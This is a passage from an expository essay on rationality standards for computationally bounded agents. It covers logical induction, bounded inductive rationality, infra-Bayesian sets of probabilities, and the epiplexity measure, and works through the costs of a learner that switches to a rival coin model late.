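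For example, if an agent prices heads at 0.5 on every toss of the alternating coin, a trader can bet each time that the next toss will differ from the last. The trader gains 0.5 units per toss, forever, so the agent fails.

Garrabrant and co-authors proved that a program can satisfy the standard. Each day it considers a longer list of traders and sets prices at which they together make almost no profit. Such an agent's probabilities converge and become consistent in the limit. It also learns to predict patterns in mathematical facts before it can prove them. If no efficient program can find a pattern in some sequence of digits, the agent's probability for each possible digit approaches 1/10. The main attraction of the approach is that all these properties follow from one requirement, without assuming that any hypothesis is true.

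The main objection is that the guarantee applies only in the limit. An agent could make a trillion terrible forecasts and still satisfy the standard if it eventually improved. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use, because it has to do more computation than a growing list of traders.

Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors apply a similar idea to decisions in *bounded inductive rationality*. Each hypothesis pairs a recommended option with a predicted reward. Roughly, the agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that predict high rewards and prove accurate. The tests can become rarer but must never stop, much as Laskey's search must keep returning to every model.

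An agent with a fixed memory can't meet either standard in full. It has no room for most of the hypotheses it would need to test. A trader could also profit indefinitely in a world that runs a copy of the agent and produces the opposite of what it forecasts. At most, such an agent can aim to resist a limited list of strategies much simpler than itself. This is close to low regret against a fixed class of experts, for which theorists have finite-time bounds.

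### Sets of probabilities

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, addresses the case in which every complete model the agent can use is false. Its hypotheses can be incomplete. For example, "every second toss repeats the one before it" leaves the other tosses open, so it corresponds to a set of distributions, not just one. The agent chooses the action with the best worst-case expected utility over the set. The maximum-entropy forecast comes from a simple version of this rule that minimizes worst-case expected log loss.

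An incomplete hypothesis lets an agent use a regularity without modelling everything else. The agent can bet on every second toss and decline to bet on the others. An ordinary Bayesian would also need a model of those other tosses, and could do badly if all its models of them were wrong.

Updating a set of distributions needs care. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. If it is yellow, the agent receives 1 unit. Otherwise, the agent must bet on red or black, and receives 1 unit if it is right. A plan to bet on black succeeds whenever the ball is black or yellow, so its expected payoff is exactly 2/3. A plan to bet on red has an expected payoff of only 1/3 if there are no yellow balls, so the agent plans to bet on black.

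Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. If it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule and considers the worst case again, black may have a probability of zero, while red has at least 1/3. The agent would then bet on red and abandon its plan. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by also tracking how probable each distribution made the observation and what the agent would have received if the ball had been yellow. The distribution with no black balls has 60 yellow ones, which would have paid 1 unit two-thirds of the time. Betting on black is therefore still worth 2/3 overall, and the agent keeps to its plan.

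These extra records take memory, and a set of distributions may be much harder to store and compute with than a single one. The guarantees also still require the truth to lie in one of the agent's sets. This is a weaker condition than having a true model, and larger sets are more likely to meet it, but very large sets make it harder to choose between actions. If the set contains every distribution, the worst case is equally bad for most actions, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

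### How much a limited observer can learn

Whichever standard an agent aims for, it matters how much there is to learn within its limits. Marc Finzi and co-authors introduced a measure of this in 2026, which they call *epiplexity*. Among all the programs that assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, take the one that minimises

$$\text{length of program } P \;+\; E\big[-\log_2 P(\text{data})\big]$$

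The length of this program is the epiplexity of the data. The remaining term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that looks random to an observer with that time limit.

Suppose a cryptographic generator expands a secret key of 100 bits into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time can find the key, so to that observer the million bits contain very little information. An observer with limited time can't distinguish them from fair coin tosses, so for that observer the time-bounded entropy is about a million bits and the epiplexity is close to zero, because there is no usable structure. The alternating coin also has low epiplexity, but because a very short program captures its structure and leaves almost nothing unexplained.

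Epiplexity gives "accuracy within a budget" a clearer meaning, though it is not a rule for updating beliefs. If the best program for some data is longer than M bits, an agent with M bits of memory can't store it and must use a worse one. Finding the best program is intractable in general, so Finzi and co-authors estimate epiplexity from trained neural networks. One estimate adds up how much worse the network's forecasts were during training than at the end. However, the definition limits computing time rather than memory, and it applies to a whole data set, so it does not determine what an agent should keep while the data are still arriving.

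### One learner under each standard

These standards give different results for a learner that keeps a single model and switches late. Suppose each toss of a coin differs from the one before with a probability of 0.9. The learner starts by treating the coin as fair. To save computation, it tests a rival model, which uses the correct probability of 0.9, on only one toss in ten. It switches when the rival is 20 bits ahead, or odds of about a million to one. The rival gains 0.53 bits per test on average, so the switch comes after about 38 tests, or 380 tosses. By then the learner has lost about 200 bits more than the rival would have.

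The learner does badly at first when measured by its closeness to the ideal. An even mixture of the two models would lose at most one bit more in total than the rival. But over a million tosses the learner's extra loss averages only 0.0002 bits per toss, so it looks poor or excellent depending on how many tosses are recorded.

Whether late switching is boundedly optimal depends on how much the saved computation is worth. Over 10,000 tosses, the mixture runs the second model about 9,000 more times than the late-switching learner does. Late switching is better than the mixture if the computation for one run is worth more than about 0.022 bits of loss. If only one coin in ten behaves this way and the rest are fair, the threshold falls to about 0.002 bits. The learner also has to do better than other programs that use little computation, including one that switches at 10 bits and so loses only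 half as much. If the learner ran the second model on every toss, it would already have both forecasts and could average them with almost no extra computation, so it would have no good reason to use only one.

The information-cost rule gives a different answer because it has no term for the computation needed to run the rival. Suppose the learner's default gives the rival a probability of one in a million, and the rule counts a bit of information the same as a bit of loss. Moving entirely to the rival then adds a one-time penalty of 20 bits and reduces the loss by 0.53 bits per toss, so the learner should switch at once if it knows the size of this reduction and expects more than 38 further tosses. Caution about an improbable model can justify some delay, but it cannot justify testing the model on only one toss in ten.

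Logical induction is much less strict about a single delay. A trader that bets on change while the learner still prices it at 0.5 makes about 150 units before the switch and nothing afterwards. Its gains are finite, so it has not exploited the learner, and this would hold even if the learner had waited a million tosses. But if the coin keeps alternating between two habits and the learner is late every time, a trader that recognises the changes sooner can profit without limit. The learner also fails the test of bounded inductive rationality, because it never tries any hypothesis except its one rival.

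In the worst case, the switch is a bigger problem than the delay. A forecast of one half loses exactly one bit per toss whatever the coin does. After switching, the learner loses 3.3 bits per toss if the coin starts repeating itself. If the learner reset its score to zero when it switched, it would take about 90 tosses to switch back and would lose about 200 bits more than if it had stayed with "fair". If it knows only that the toss changes at least 80% of the time, it should forecast a change with probability 0.8, which guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.72 bits per toss. With the rival's 0.9, the expected loss could be as high as 0.79 bits.
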